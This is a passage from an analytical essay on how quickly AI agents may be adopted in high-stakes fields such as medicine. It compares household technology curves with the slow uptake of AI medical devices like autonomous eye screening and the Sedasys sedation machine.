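The sepsis tool was a narrow predictor, and agents in 2026 can do far more. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional tasks that took experts an average of seven hours. On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as equal to or better than a human professional's 83% of the time. Much stronger models have come out since.

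But the model's work was worse in the other 17% of cases, and the score does not measure how much worse. In high-stakes work the worst answers matter most, which is the reason to measure reliability separately from accuracy, as Kapoor and Narayanan propose in a paper that the Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes. They call a system reliable if it behaves consistently from one run to the next, copes with small changes, fails predictably and respects safety constraints. According to Tawil, they found that nearly two years of rapid progress in capability had brought only modest gains in reliability, and that OpenAI's models from the end of 2025 were not much more reliable than those from a year and a half earlier.

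Small error rates also add up when an agent works through many steps. If each step has a 99% chance of success and errors are independent, an agent completes 50 steps without an error only about 60% of the time. Newer models may have improved on this, and an agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes does better than the formula suggests. If developers can make agents that reliable in the laboratory, fewer rounds of use and improvement will be needed, and that would be the most direct way for better agents to prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong.

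*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, disputes the choice of reference class. It compares AI with search, social media and the smartphone, which took off within years, and argues that no earlier technology could substitute for human thought. The reply accepts that institutions absorb AI slowly, but treats this as a fact about institutions that reveals little about AI. That may be right about how profound AI's effects will eventually be, but when agents enter high-stakes roles depends mostly on how fast institutions move.

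Narayanan and Kapoor object that the popular chart of ChatGPT's first 100 million users compares it with social networks, which are of little use until many people have joined, and with Spotify, which was initially invitation-only. They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users. The objection weakens Epoch AI's comparison of ChatGPT with recent apps but doesn't affect its household trend lines.

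Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, holds that AI which improves itself would change this timeline. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the limits they describe lie in the organisations and laws around AI, so a better technical design would not remove them. They also admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did learn to improve itself. By July 2026, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, was defending the framework as correct "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs.

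The most recent statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), concedes more about safety. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they criticise people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake, and give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. If people resist a safer machine, something other than safety is delaying it. They also ask whether drug testing could be faster, for instance through computer simulation. Narayanan and Kapoor had already described their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction", and a government that followed the 2026 paper's advice would shorten some of the delays they predicted in 2025.

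## What the smartphone and HDTV curves measure

Forecasts that AI agents will spread as fast as consumer products rely largely on charts of household purchases. The figures in those charts are mostly sound, but buying a television is a very different decision from letting software choose a patient's treatment. The way forecasters draw the charts can also make television adoption look faster than it was.

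Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026) gives the share of American adults who owned a smartphone from May 2011, when Pew first asked, to June 2026. For HDTV, the market research firm Leichtman Research Group surveyed 1,200 to 1,300 American households in a typical year. Its results appeared in trade press articles such as TV Tech's *More than one-third of U.S. homes now have HDTV*, Advanced Television's *HDTVs in over two thirds of US homes* (2012) and Satellite Markets' *HDTV Now in 80% of U.S. Homes* (2015).

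| Date | Adults who own a smartphone | Households with an HDTV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | not surveyed | 17% |
| 2008 | not surveyed | 34% |
| May 2011 | 35% | |
| January 2012 | 39% | 69% |
| Spring 2015 | 67% | 81% |
| November 2016 | 77% | |
| February 2021 | 85% | |
| June 2026 | 91% | |

Pew switched from telephone interviews to web and postal surveys in 2023, which may explain some of the rise after 2021.

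HDTV and smartphones both spread more slowly than their reputations suggest. HDTV adoption rose from 17% to 69% in five years. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, that is a logistic growth rate (r) of about 0.48 per year and a takeover time, the time to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, of about nine years. Smartphone adoption rose from 35% to 77% in five and a half years, for a takeover time of about 13 years with the same ceiling, or about 11 with a ceiling of 92%. AI has recently spread among American businesses at a similar rate, with a takeover time of about nine years.

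### Start dates

HDTV spread fairly quickly after the first sets went on sale, but engineers had already worked on it for decades, so counting from the start of development makes it one of the slower technologies of its time. For an AI agent that is already on sale, adoption counted from the date of sale is the fair comparison, but a forecast for an agent that still needs clinical trials has to include the years before sale.

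The choice of start date also affects the claim that AI has spread faster than the personal computer and the internet. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) measures each technology from its choice of first mass-market product. These were the IBM PC in August 1981 for the computer, the opening to commercial traffic in April 1995 for the internet, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 for generative AI. On those dates, AI reached 39.5% of adults after two years, while the internet reached 20% after two years and the PC reached 20% after three.

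Their rule is reasonable, and they applied it to all three technologies, but people had used both computers and the internet before those dates. Epoch AI considered dating AI from GPT-3, an earlier language model, which would add about two years. Counting from the first language models would add decades, but Epoch AI rejects this because models before about 2020 were much less useful. With the GPT-3 date, AI took about four years to reach 39.5%, which is still quick but can no longer be compared with the internet's adoption after two years.

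Takeover time doesn't depend on a start date, but it leaves out any wait for approval. Adoption of the eye-disease software would look four years quicker if measured from the start of national payment instead of from the end of its trial.

### Products that never reached the chart

Charts of famous technologies leave out the ones that failed. Techzoda (2012), a blog that summarised a Leichtman survey, reported that by the end of 2011, 80% of Americans surveyed had heard of 3D television, but only 5% were strongly interested in buying a set and fewer than 3% had one. 3D television never caught on. HDTV was once about as rare, at 3% of American television sets in 2004, but by 2015 its share was 65%. The two 3% figures count different things (households and sets), but a forecaster who looked only at them would have had little reason to expect such different outcomes.

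Epoch AI's trend lines also leave out such failures. If fewer than half of the products in a class ever reach 70% of households, the typical product never does, however quickly the successful ones got there.

The objection is weaker for AI agents in general than for any particular agent. Televisions kept selling after 3D models failed, and agents could likewise become common in hospitals even if most early products disappear. But a forecast that a specific drug-prescribing agent will follow the smartphone curve would be wrong if that agent disappeared.

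### One set per household

Leichtman counted a household as having HDTV if it had at least one high-definition set. In January 2012, 69% of households qualified, yet close to 60% of all television sets in the country were still not high definition. Many families had put an HDTV in the living room and kept their old sets elsewhere.

Owning an HDTV did not always mean watching high-definition programmes. In a survey from around 2007, about a quarter of households owned an HDTV, and people who watched HD programmes spent 45% of their viewing time on HD channels, according to TV Tech's *About 25 percent of U.S. households own HDTVs, HD confusion continues*. At about the same time, Leichtman estimated that 53% of HDTV households got HD programmes from a cable, satellite or similar provider. Multiplying these three figures gives about 6% of all viewing time, roughly a quarter of the ownership rate.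 This estimate is rough because it leaves out programmes received through an aerial and assumes that HDTV owners watched as much television as everyone else.

The HDTV surveys relied on what people reported, which was sometimes wrong. In the 2008 survey, about 18% of people with an HDTV thought they were watching HD programmes when they were not. In the earlier survey, more than 20% of all adults believed their household had an HD DVD player, far more than manufacturers had sold. Surveys of AI use also rely on what people report, but they may undercount use because people can overlook AI built into other software. Equitable Growth treats its own figures as a lower bound for that reason.

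Smartphones became more common without people necessarily depending on them more. Pew Research Center also tracks adults who own a smartphone but have no broadband at home. Their share fell from 20% in 2018 to 15% in 2021, while ownership rose from 77% to 85%. People in that group rely on their phones for much more than people who also have a laptop and a fast connection, but both groups count equally in an ownership curve.

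Estimates of AI adoption depend on whether they count firms or workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau, and that about 41% of workers used generative AI in November. An employee who uses a chatbot can count toward the worker figure even if the employer doesn't know about it.

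### Suppliers and rules

The HDTV curve partly reflects decisions by broadcasters and cable companies, not just households, because an HDTV is of limited use without HD programmes. Techzoda reported that the average household with cable, satellite or telephone-company television received 75 HD channels by the end of 2011, up from 26 five years earlier.

Television is also a regulated industry, so part of the HDTV curve may reflect public policy. Digital broadcasts can be in standard definition, so a rule about digital reception need not require anyone to buy an HDTV. But it could make people replace old sets sooner, and any HDTVs they bought would count toward adoption just as an enthusiast's would. Before applying HDTV's speed to an agent, a forecaster would need to know how much of that speed came from such rules and whether the agent will have similar help.

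### Hours of work

The gap between adoption and use is much wider for AI at work than it was for HDTV. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick and colleagues found that 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The version of the paper published in 2026 gives 45% of adults and 1% to 7% of work hours for late 2024.

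Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* shows lower figures in its newest survey round, from August 2026, than in the spring. AI assisted with 5.3% of work hours, down from 6.3%, and 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs, down from 45%. Overall use fell from 62% to 60.8%. August is a holiday month, and a single lower reading after two years of growth doesn't establish a decline. But a steep curve fitted to the figures up to May would have predicted August figures that were too high.

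The tracker also shows that AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time the PC took. That is a striking result for first use, but AI's lead at work is recent. In 2024 Bick and colleagues found that AI and the PC had spread at similar rates at work, and that AI's overall lead came from use at home, probably because the PC was less portable and cost more. Evans, in *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, makes a similar comparison with smartphones, noting that ChatGPT users didn't have to buy a thousand-dollar device first. If so, AI spread quickly partly because people already had smartphones.

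Evans also asked why so many people who know how to use ChatGPT find a use for it only once a week. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026, last updated November 18) reports that nearly 90% of generative AI users use it every week, but still only about a quarter use it every day. With adoption at 62%, roughly 15% of adults are daily users. The lab also reports that one survey shows a decrease in use at work while two show continued growth. One of those two, Gallup's, found that 52% of workers used AI in the second quarter of 2026 and 15% used it daily, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

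Surveys that ask about particular tasks are more useful for forecasting AI use in high-stakes work. Equitable Growth asked workers which of their main tasks they regularly used generative AI for. The share was highest for reading documents for technical information, at 61.3%. Among personal financial advisers, 79.7% used generative AI at work, but that includes anyone who used it for any part of the job, such as drafting letters. The figure doesn't measure how often AI influences what clients do with their savings.

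No worker in the survey reported using AI to collect specimens from patients, help with medical procedures or drive trucks. Equitable Growth suggests that responsibility and liability may limit AI in work that involves care or safety. These tasks are weak evidence for that, because they are physical and a chatbot could not do them. The samples are also small. Equitable Growth included tasks with as few as 20 responses, and if 14% of workers used AI for a task, there would be about a 5% chance that 20 randomly chosen workers would all say no.

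### Arrival and use across countries

Economists who compare countries have long distinguished when a technology arrives from how much people use it. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, a delay they call the adoption lag.

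They inferred the lag from how use of the technology grew after it arrived. In their model, producers keep adopting new versions of a technology, such as better tractors, and each new version adds less to output as the number of versions grows. Use therefore grows fast at first and then more slowly. How much growth has slowed in a country indicates how long the technology has been there, even if nobody recorded its arrival.

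Adoption lags vary widely. Comin and Hobijn (2008), an earlier version of the paper, gives an average lag of 47 years with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variance, and differences between countries explained 18%. A forecaster's choice of past technologies for the reference class therefore matters more than the choice of countries.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found that the average adoption lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Part of that fall may come from the dates, because a technology invented after 2000 cannot yet have taken 30 years to arrive anywhere. The dates are unlikely to explain all of it, since Comin and Hobijn found that adoption sped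 up throughout the two centuries they studied.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) found that poor countries' adoption lags moved closer to those of rich countries, while the gap in intensity of use widened. According to Fink and colleagues, developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones, although the gap is starting to close for technologies from after 2000. The comparison with hospitals is loose, because poor countries often lack money and infrastructure that an American hospital has. But it does show that a technology can arrive early and still be used lightly for a long time.

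Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies do not spread along a logistic (S-shaped) curve once researchers measure how much each adopter uses them. One reason is that the share of homes with electricity cannot exceed 100%, while the electricity each home uses can keep rising for decades. This reason doesn't apply to the share of loan decisions that agents make, which also cannot exceed 100%. But a forecaster who assumes that this share will follow the same curve as the share of banks with an agent is making a second forecast, which needs its own evidence.

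### What household curves predict well

Household curves are a good guide to access, familiarity and informal use, because these depend mainly on what individuals choose to do. Even so, the forecast depends on which data are used. A logistic curve with a 100% ceiling, drawn through Pew's smartphone ownership figures for May 2011 and July 2013, gives 78% for November 2016, when the actual figure was 77%. Using the May 2013 survey instead of July's raises the forecast to 85%. By February 2021 both curves are too high, at 94% and 97% against an actual 85%, because ownership growth slowed more than a curve with a 100% ceiling allows.

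Software updates spread much faster than either device. Epoch AI notes that half of eligible iPhones switched to a new version of Apple's operating system in about five weeks, and 70% in about five months. An AI company that adds a feature to a popular app could reach most of its users about as quickly, and they would become familiar with the feature without deciding to adopt it.

Older people are a useful test because they take up new technology late and need the most medical care. In late 2025, about 34% of Americans aged 65 and over had used an AI service in the previous week, which Epoch AI compares with smartphone ownership in the same age group around 2015 and 2016. By June 2026, 79% of that group owned a smartphone. If AI use followed the same path, about four in five older Americans would use it every week by the mid-2030s, or perhaps sooner, since they would not need to buy a new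 device. Many patients would then ask a chatbot about their symptoms before seeing a doctor, whether or not their hospital allowed AI agents to treat people.

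## Medical devices: why some spread in a few years and others hardly at all

AI medical devices are the closest thing to a track record for AI agents in high-stakes work. The FDA's list of them goes back to 1995, and some have their own billing codes, so researchers can count how often American doctors charge for using them. A few have spread quickly, but most of those with codes appear in almost no bills.

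### From FDA authorisation to a hospital's purchase

A company needs the FDA's permission to sell a medical device in the United States, and there are three ways to get it. Under the 510(k) route, the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, the strictest route, is for devices that could cause serious injury or illness.

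*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. Of these, 668 took the 510(k) route, 20 went through De Novo and three through premarket approval. A 510(k) application doesn't always need new clinical evidence, and about a third of the AI devices that took this route trace their equivalence back to devices with no AI. The FDA's published summaries mention a randomised trial for only six devices.

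An agent that chose treatments would have few predicates to cite, so it would probably have to take one of the two routes that only 23 of those devices took. In November 2025, Bergman, Patel and Shah wrote in *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* that the FDA had not yet approved any device that used a large language model. The usual speed of AI clearances is therefore weak evidence of how long an agent would wait.

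The FDA is not the main obstacle for ordinary AI devices. It had authorised 1,357 of them by December 2025, nearly twice as many as in July 2023, according to Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They could link only 34 devices to a registered trial, and only three to a trial that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. They probably missed some trials, because they took trial numbers from the summaries the FDA publishes at clearance, and a company may run its trial later.

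The next hurdle is a billing code. The AMA gives a permanent code to a service if the FDA has approved the product, the evidence is strong and doctors already perform the service widely. Most AI services start with temporary codes, which are mainly for collecting data on use and which the AMA reviews after five years. In December 2024, *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* (Dogra, Silva and Rajpurkar, 2024) reported only two machine-learning products with permanent codes. The wide-use requirement is somewhat circular, because few hospitals will use a service widely if insurers don't reliably pay for it.

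A billing code also needs a price. Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, prices a doctor's service by adding up values for the doctor's work, the costs of running the practice and malpractice costs. When software reads an image without a doctor, the value for the doctor's work is zero. Medicare partly makes up for this in the code for autonomous eye screening by allowing 1.34 units for practice costs, against 0.53 for the equivalent service without AI, according to *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023). But the agency that runs Medicare has acknowledged that software costs fit badly into the formula. The problem is likely to recur with AI agents, because much of the payment is for labour and agents are sold mainly as a way to reduce it.

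Insurers then decide whether to cover the service. Medicare can decide nationally or leave the decision to regional contractors, and private insurers apply their own criteria. For hospital inpatients, Medicare can also add a temporary payment for new technology, lasting up to three years. Viz.ai's software, which alerts doctors to suspected strokes, was the first AI product to get this payment. Medicare denied the payment to software that flags suspected blood clots in the lungs, because it didn't seem substantially better than what hospitals already had.

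Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that insurers pay for cleared devices regardless of the evidence on outcomes, so companies gain more from reaching the market early than from running trials. Medicare's refusals suggest that it is more selective, at least about extra payments. Dogra and colleagues also describe a new Medicare pathway that aims to decide national coverage within six months of FDA authorisation. It would have shortened the eye-disease software's wait for coverage by years, but Medicare expects to accept only about five products a year.

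Finally, a hospital or clinic has to buy the product and fit it into its work. Wu and colleagues found at least one bill for an AI procedure in 71% of the postal areas with an academic hospital, compared with 9% of the others. In a Dutch survey that they cite, 57% of academic hospitals and 14% of general hospitals used AI in patient care. The main obstacles to using AI in radiology in the same survey were budgets and connecting the software to existing computer systems.

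Companies also promote these products directly to doctors. Bergman and colleagues found that makers of AI devices paid American clinicians $59.3 million between 2017 and 2023, and that most recipients received meals. HeartFlow, which sells the most frequently billed AI product, made about a fifth of these payments to cardiologists. The payments may have encouraged use, or HeartFlow may have spent money where it already had customers.

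### What insurance claims show

Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for 16 AI procedures that had their own billing codes. Only two had more than 10,000 claims. The table shows those two, the next two, and one that is unusually close to what people expect of AI agents. The private prices are medians of the prices that the insurer Anthem negotiated in California and New York.

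| Procedure | Code in use from | Medicare price | Private price | Claims by June 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coronary blood-flow analysis | 2018 | $930.34 | $909.77 | 67,306 |
| Diabetic eye screening | January 2021 | $45.36 | $127.81 | 15,097 |
| Coronary plaque analysis | January 2021 | none | $692.91 | 4,459 |
| Liver MRI analysis | January 2021 | none | $371.55 | 2,428 |
| Autonomous insulin dosing | January 2023 | none | not reported | 1 |

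The 16 procedures together account for about 91,500 claims, or roughly one in every 120,000. Two had no claims. Many were very new. Half had had a code for about a year or less, and the insulin system's single claim covers only five months.

Eye screening, plaque analysis and liver analysis got their billing codes on the same day, so they can be roughly compared. Private insurers agreed to pay far more for the plaque and liver analyses, yet doctors billed for eye screening more than three times as often as for either. Eye screening was the only one with a permanent code and a national Medicare price. It also has far more potential patients, so the code and the price can't explain the whole difference.

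Doctors billed for coronary analysis roughly twice as often as for eye screening, at about 13,000 claims a year compared with 6,000, counting only the years each service had a billing code. Coronary analysis has over four times as many claims in total, partly because it has had a code for about three years longer.

*AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a different database, which covers adults with private insurance. Between 2018 and 2023, 8,272 of 15,994,063 adults (about 0.05%) had care that involved billable AI software, for a total of 14,133 uses. Three quarters of the uses were the same coronary analysis that dominates Wu and colleagues' results.

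Over the same years, annual use rose from 335 to 6,939, or about 83% a year. In the logistic formula this gives an r of about 0.61, higher than HDTV's 0.48. At that pace, use grows tenfold about every 3.8 years and would reach one use a year for every hundred adults in about 2028. A chart showing only growth would hide this low level of use and make AI software in medicine look like a consumer success.

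The 0.05% figure is less discouraging than it looks, because most adults don't need a coronary analysis or a diabetic eye test in any given year, and the ceiling for these products is therefore far below 100% of insured adults. Some of the growth came from new products getting codes rather than from more doctors adopting each product, so the r for a typical product is probably lower than 0.61.

Claims data also miss a lot of AI use. Hospitals pay for some software as part of a scanner, and the code for computer-aided mammograms doesn't separate current AI from programs from the 1990s. Unbilled pilot projects and the temporary Medicare payments for the stroke software don't appear in the data. Both databases mainly cover people under 65, while much of American medical care goes to older people. Wu and colleagues' database holds roughly 40% of US claims, so national use would be perhaps two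 and a half times their counts, which is still very little.

Claims probably undercount assistive software the most. Radiology accounts for 78% of authorised AI devices, and a radiologist who uses AI to read a scan usually bills for the reading as before. An autonomous system leaves no doctor's reading to bill, so a clinic that wants payment has to use the system's own billing code. Claims should therefore be a better measure of autonomous use than of medical AI use in general, and they show little autonomous use.

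### Eye screening without a doctor

Few autonomous medical systems could have a better case for rapid adoption than software that screens for diabetic eye disease. The disease affects about a third of people with diabetes and is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. It often has no early symptoms, so guidelines recommend yearly eye exams. But only 50–60% of Medicare patients with diabetes got one, and the figure was 30–40% in smaller health systems and poorer urban populations, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*.

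LumineticsCore, software that the FDA authorised in 2018, lets an ordinary clinic screen for diabetic eye disease. In its trial of 900 patients, it detected 87.2% of those with disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. After the American Diabetes Association's endorsement, the organisation that publishes a widely used set of quality measures for health plans reworded them so that an autonomous AI examination would count, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. This gave health plans their own reason to want the test. A billing code and a national price followed in 2021.

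Fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI screening for eye disease between 2019 and 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, although clinics had no billing code for it in two of those years. The manufacturer now reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system, but that figure doesn't show how many patients each clinic screens.

Eye screening's adoption, at less than 5% after five years, is not clearly slower than a household product's. On Epoch AI's trend lines, a new technology takes about eight years to reach 10%. A logistic curve that reaches 10% in year eight, with a takeover time of eight years, would be at about 2% in year five. Because the 5% figure is an upper limit, it's hard to tell whether eye screening is ahead of that curve or behind it. The four-year wait for national payment, however, is unusual.

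Lack of benefit doesn't explain the low use well. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which the software increased both screening and follow-up care among young people. Some of the manufacturer's staff are co-authors, but randomisation limits how much their involvement could have affected the result.

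Money is a more likely explanation. Medicare pays $45.36 per patient, and some researchers argue that a clinic may lose money on every patient it screens at that rate. Private insurers pay nearly three times as much, but that does little for clinics whose patients are mostly older or poorer.

Adoption also depends on the work that remains after software takes over the diagnosis. Somebody has to photograph the patient's retina, and Wu and colleagues cite studies in which poor lighting, slow internet connections and the need for patient consent affected how well such systems worked in practice. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues, 2023), written entirely by employees of the manufacturer, notes that clinics had earlier tried photographing patients' eyes and sending the images to specialists elsewhere, with limited success. If sparing patients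 the visit to a specialist didn't raise screening rates much, reading the images was probably not the main bottleneck, and replacing the distant specialist with software would help only by giving the patient an answer on the spot.

### The Sedasys sedation machine

Sedasys took over more of a doctor's job than eye-screening software does, because it gave patients a drug that can stop them breathing. Ethicon, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, designed it to deliver propofol, a fast-acting sedative, to healthy adults having a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper digestive tract. Propofol's label restricts its use to people trained in general anaesthesia, but Sedasys allowed nurses and doctors without that training to give it.

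FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) describes how Sedasys worked. A clinician entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight and gave it over three minutes. It then monitored the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and used a sound or vibration to prompt the patient to squeeze a handset. If oxygen levels began to fall, it paused the drug and restarted at a lower rate. If they fell further, it stopped the drug, and only a clinician could restart it. Only a clinician could raise the dose, so the machine was autonomous in lowering it and assistive in raising it, which is presumably why the FDA called it "semi-autonomous".

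The commercial case looked excellent. Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) estimated that 15 million Americans were candidates for the procedures. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) reported that sedation with the machine would cost $150 to $200, compared with $2,000 for the usual method.

The FDA granted the machine a faster review in April 2008, and in May 2009 its advisory panel voted 8–2 for approval with conditions. The FDA still refused, in a letter that the American Society of Anesthesiologists supported, according to Becker's ASC's *J&J’s Ethicon Endo-Surgery Receives Canadian, European Approval for Computer-Assisted Sedation System*. Some patients in the trial had become more deeply sedated than intended, and the FDA wanted evidence that a training programme could prepare non-specialists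 to handle this. Canada and Europe approved the machine in May 2010. The FDA approved it in May 2013, five years after granting the faster review, once an independent body had developed a training course.

Approval required an anaesthesia professional to be on site and immediately available, though not in the room. A team member also had to monitor the sedation and do nothing else.

The FDA offered a way to lift the first condition. In one follow-up study, teams would sedate 7,430 patients, enough to show with 99% confidence that anaesthesia professionals had to rescue no more than one patient in 1,000. The study would fail if there were two rescues, or one that resulted from poor training. In a smaller study of 866 patients, one confirmed failure to respond to an alarm would keep the condition in place. This resembles the learning loop that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which a system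 has to be used before it can be used more widely. But four hospitals each sedating 20 patients a day could have finished the larger study in less than five months, so the study alone can't explain what happened next.

The Sedasys anesthesia machine went on sale in October 2014, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, which lists it as a failed innovation. Four hospitals were using it by the middle of 2015, Gizmodo reported, and Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in March 2016. Gapinski reported in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* that the company told Outpatient Surgery magazine it wanted to concentrate on higher-growth products. The company had announced a month earlier that it would cut about 3,000 jobs in its medical device business, so a slow seller was in a weak position whatever its merits.

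There are several possible explanations for the poor sales. The American Society of Anesthesiologists, whose members stood to lose work to the machine, campaigned against it. The society dropped its opposition after the machine's use had been limited to routine procedures, but by then the requirement to have a professional on site had removed part of the saving. Many patients also had no anaesthesiologist for the machine to replace. According to the FDA, the standard practice was for a nurse to give older sedatives under the gastroenterologist's direction. A hospital that worked this way would have paid for a machine without saving a specialist's fee.

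Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, give clinical reasons instead. Sedasys could only reduce sedation, its dosing schedule was too slow for short back-to-back procedures, and moderate sedation left both patients and doctors dissatisfied. Mahmoud and Mason are anaesthesiologists, so they may be inclined to blame the machine. Doctors in the trial were more satisfied with Sedasys than with the standard method, but the trial compared it with the older sedatives and not with propofol given by an anaesthesiologist, which a dissatisfied doctor could choose instead.

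Another product's history supports their view. Fospropofol, a drug that the body converts into propofol, won FDA approval in December 2008, but its maker later stopped selling it in the United States. The drug involved no automation and threatened nobody's job. Mahmoud and Mason think it probably failed because it took up to 13 minutes to work, patients recovered more slowly, and it had side effects such as itching. If endoscopy units rejected a drug for being slow, they could well have rejected a machine for the same reason.

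Sedasys is a test of the argument that institutions would move faster if the potential gains were larger. It offered a tenfold saving on paper, a market of 15 million patients and the backing of one of the largest companies in health care. The FDA still took five years to approve it and attached conditions that reduced the potential gains, and hospitals that were free to buy the machine mostly didn't. An AI agent that could handle any level of sedation, and speed it up, would avoid several of these problems, but it would have to justify a much riskier task to the same professional society and the FDA.

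### Products that spread further

The most widely adopted product in this record faced almost no barriers to adoption. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that more than half of US hospitals deployed the Epic sepsis alarm. The alarm missed two thirds of cases and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Wu and colleagues explain that Epic's prediction tools fall outside FDA regulation and that hospitals mostly pay for them as part of a larger software subscription. A hospital that already kept its records with Epic therefore needed no billing code, separate payment or new equipment.

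Computer-controlled dosing has also done well where it kept the anaesthetist in charge. In target-controlled infusion, the anaesthetist chooses a concentration of the drug, and a pump uses a mathematical model of the body to work out how fast to deliver it. Regulators approved the first pumps for propofol in 1996, and according to Mahmoud and Mason the method is now routine in many countries and treats millions of patients a year. The United States is an exception. The pump does more of the calculation than Sedasys did, but it doesn't replace the anaesthetist, who sets the target and keeps adjusting it.

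| Product | Who decides | FDA review | Who pays | How far it spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epic sepsis alarm | Doctor, after an alert | None | Hospital, through its records subscription | More than half of US hospitals |
| Coronary blood-flow analysis | Doctor, using the software's result | Authorised | Insurer, about $930 a use | Most-billed AI procedure |
| Eye screening | Software | De Novo | Insurer, $45 from Medicare | Under 5% of diabetic patients by 2023 |
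| Sedasys | Software lowers the dose, clinician raises it | Premarket approval | Hospital, by buying the machine | A handful of hospitals, then withdrawn |

The two products that spread furthest left the decision with a doctor. They also required little new work, because one runs on records that the hospital already keeps and the other on a heart scan. The eye software requires clinics to add a test to a visit, and Sedasys required newly trained staff. Four products are too few to separate the effects of control, workflow and payment, especially since the products that leave doctors in control also tend to be the easiest to pay for and to fit into existing workflows.

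Evidence that a device works is a poor predictor of how widely it spreads. Sedasys had a large trial but hardly sold, while the sepsis alarm spread without any FDA review and then performed badly. Computer-aided detection for mammograms also spread and then disappointed. Early studies suggested that it could find up to 20% more cancers, but later research found no tangible benefit to women, according to Wu and colleagues. Dogra and colleagues report that it may even have slowed radiologists down. A well-tested agent will therefore not necessarily overtake a poorly tested one that comes free with software the hospital already has.

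Companies can sometimes avoid waiting for insurers by charging patients directly. RadNet, which runs imaging centres, lets patients pay $60 for an AI reading of their mammogram. This works for a cheap addition to a test that patients are having anyway. It would be much harder to do for a course of treatment, and it would limit the service to people who can afford it.

Agents may also fit poorly into payment rules written for narrower products. Each billing code describes one defined service, while a general system might sort urgent scans, measure a tumour and write the report within a single examination. Dogra and colleagues suggest that the AMA could create a code for coordinating several tasks, as it has for doctors who manage chronic illness, or add markers to existing codes to show how much of the work AI did. They point out that telemedicine was first billed the second way, as a variation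 on ordinary visits, before it got its own codes. Frequent updates are also a problem, because codes and coverage rules are written for products that stay the same. The FDA has proposed a way to approve certain changes to AI devices in advance, and Dogra and colleagues recommend that Medicare study it. Without something similar, an insurer that had agreed to pay for one version of an agent might have to decide again about the next.

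## Whether liability slows adoption or drives it

A doctor who is allowed to use an AI agent, and can bill for it, may still hold back for fear of being sued over a mistake. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo note in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024) that people in policy circles commonly believe liability discourages innovation, and sometimes it does. But in American operating theatres in the 1980s, fear of lawsuits helped make a new monitoring device compulsory within about three years of its coming into wide use.

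### Negligence and product liability

A patient who sues a doctor usually claims negligence. The patient has to show that the doctor took less than reasonable care and that this caused the injury. If a surgeon operates competently and the patient dies anyway, the surgeon is not liable.

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective or dangerous product even if nobody proves that the company was careless. GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit office, traces the modern American rule to a 1963 decision of the California Supreme Court, which courts in other states soon followed.

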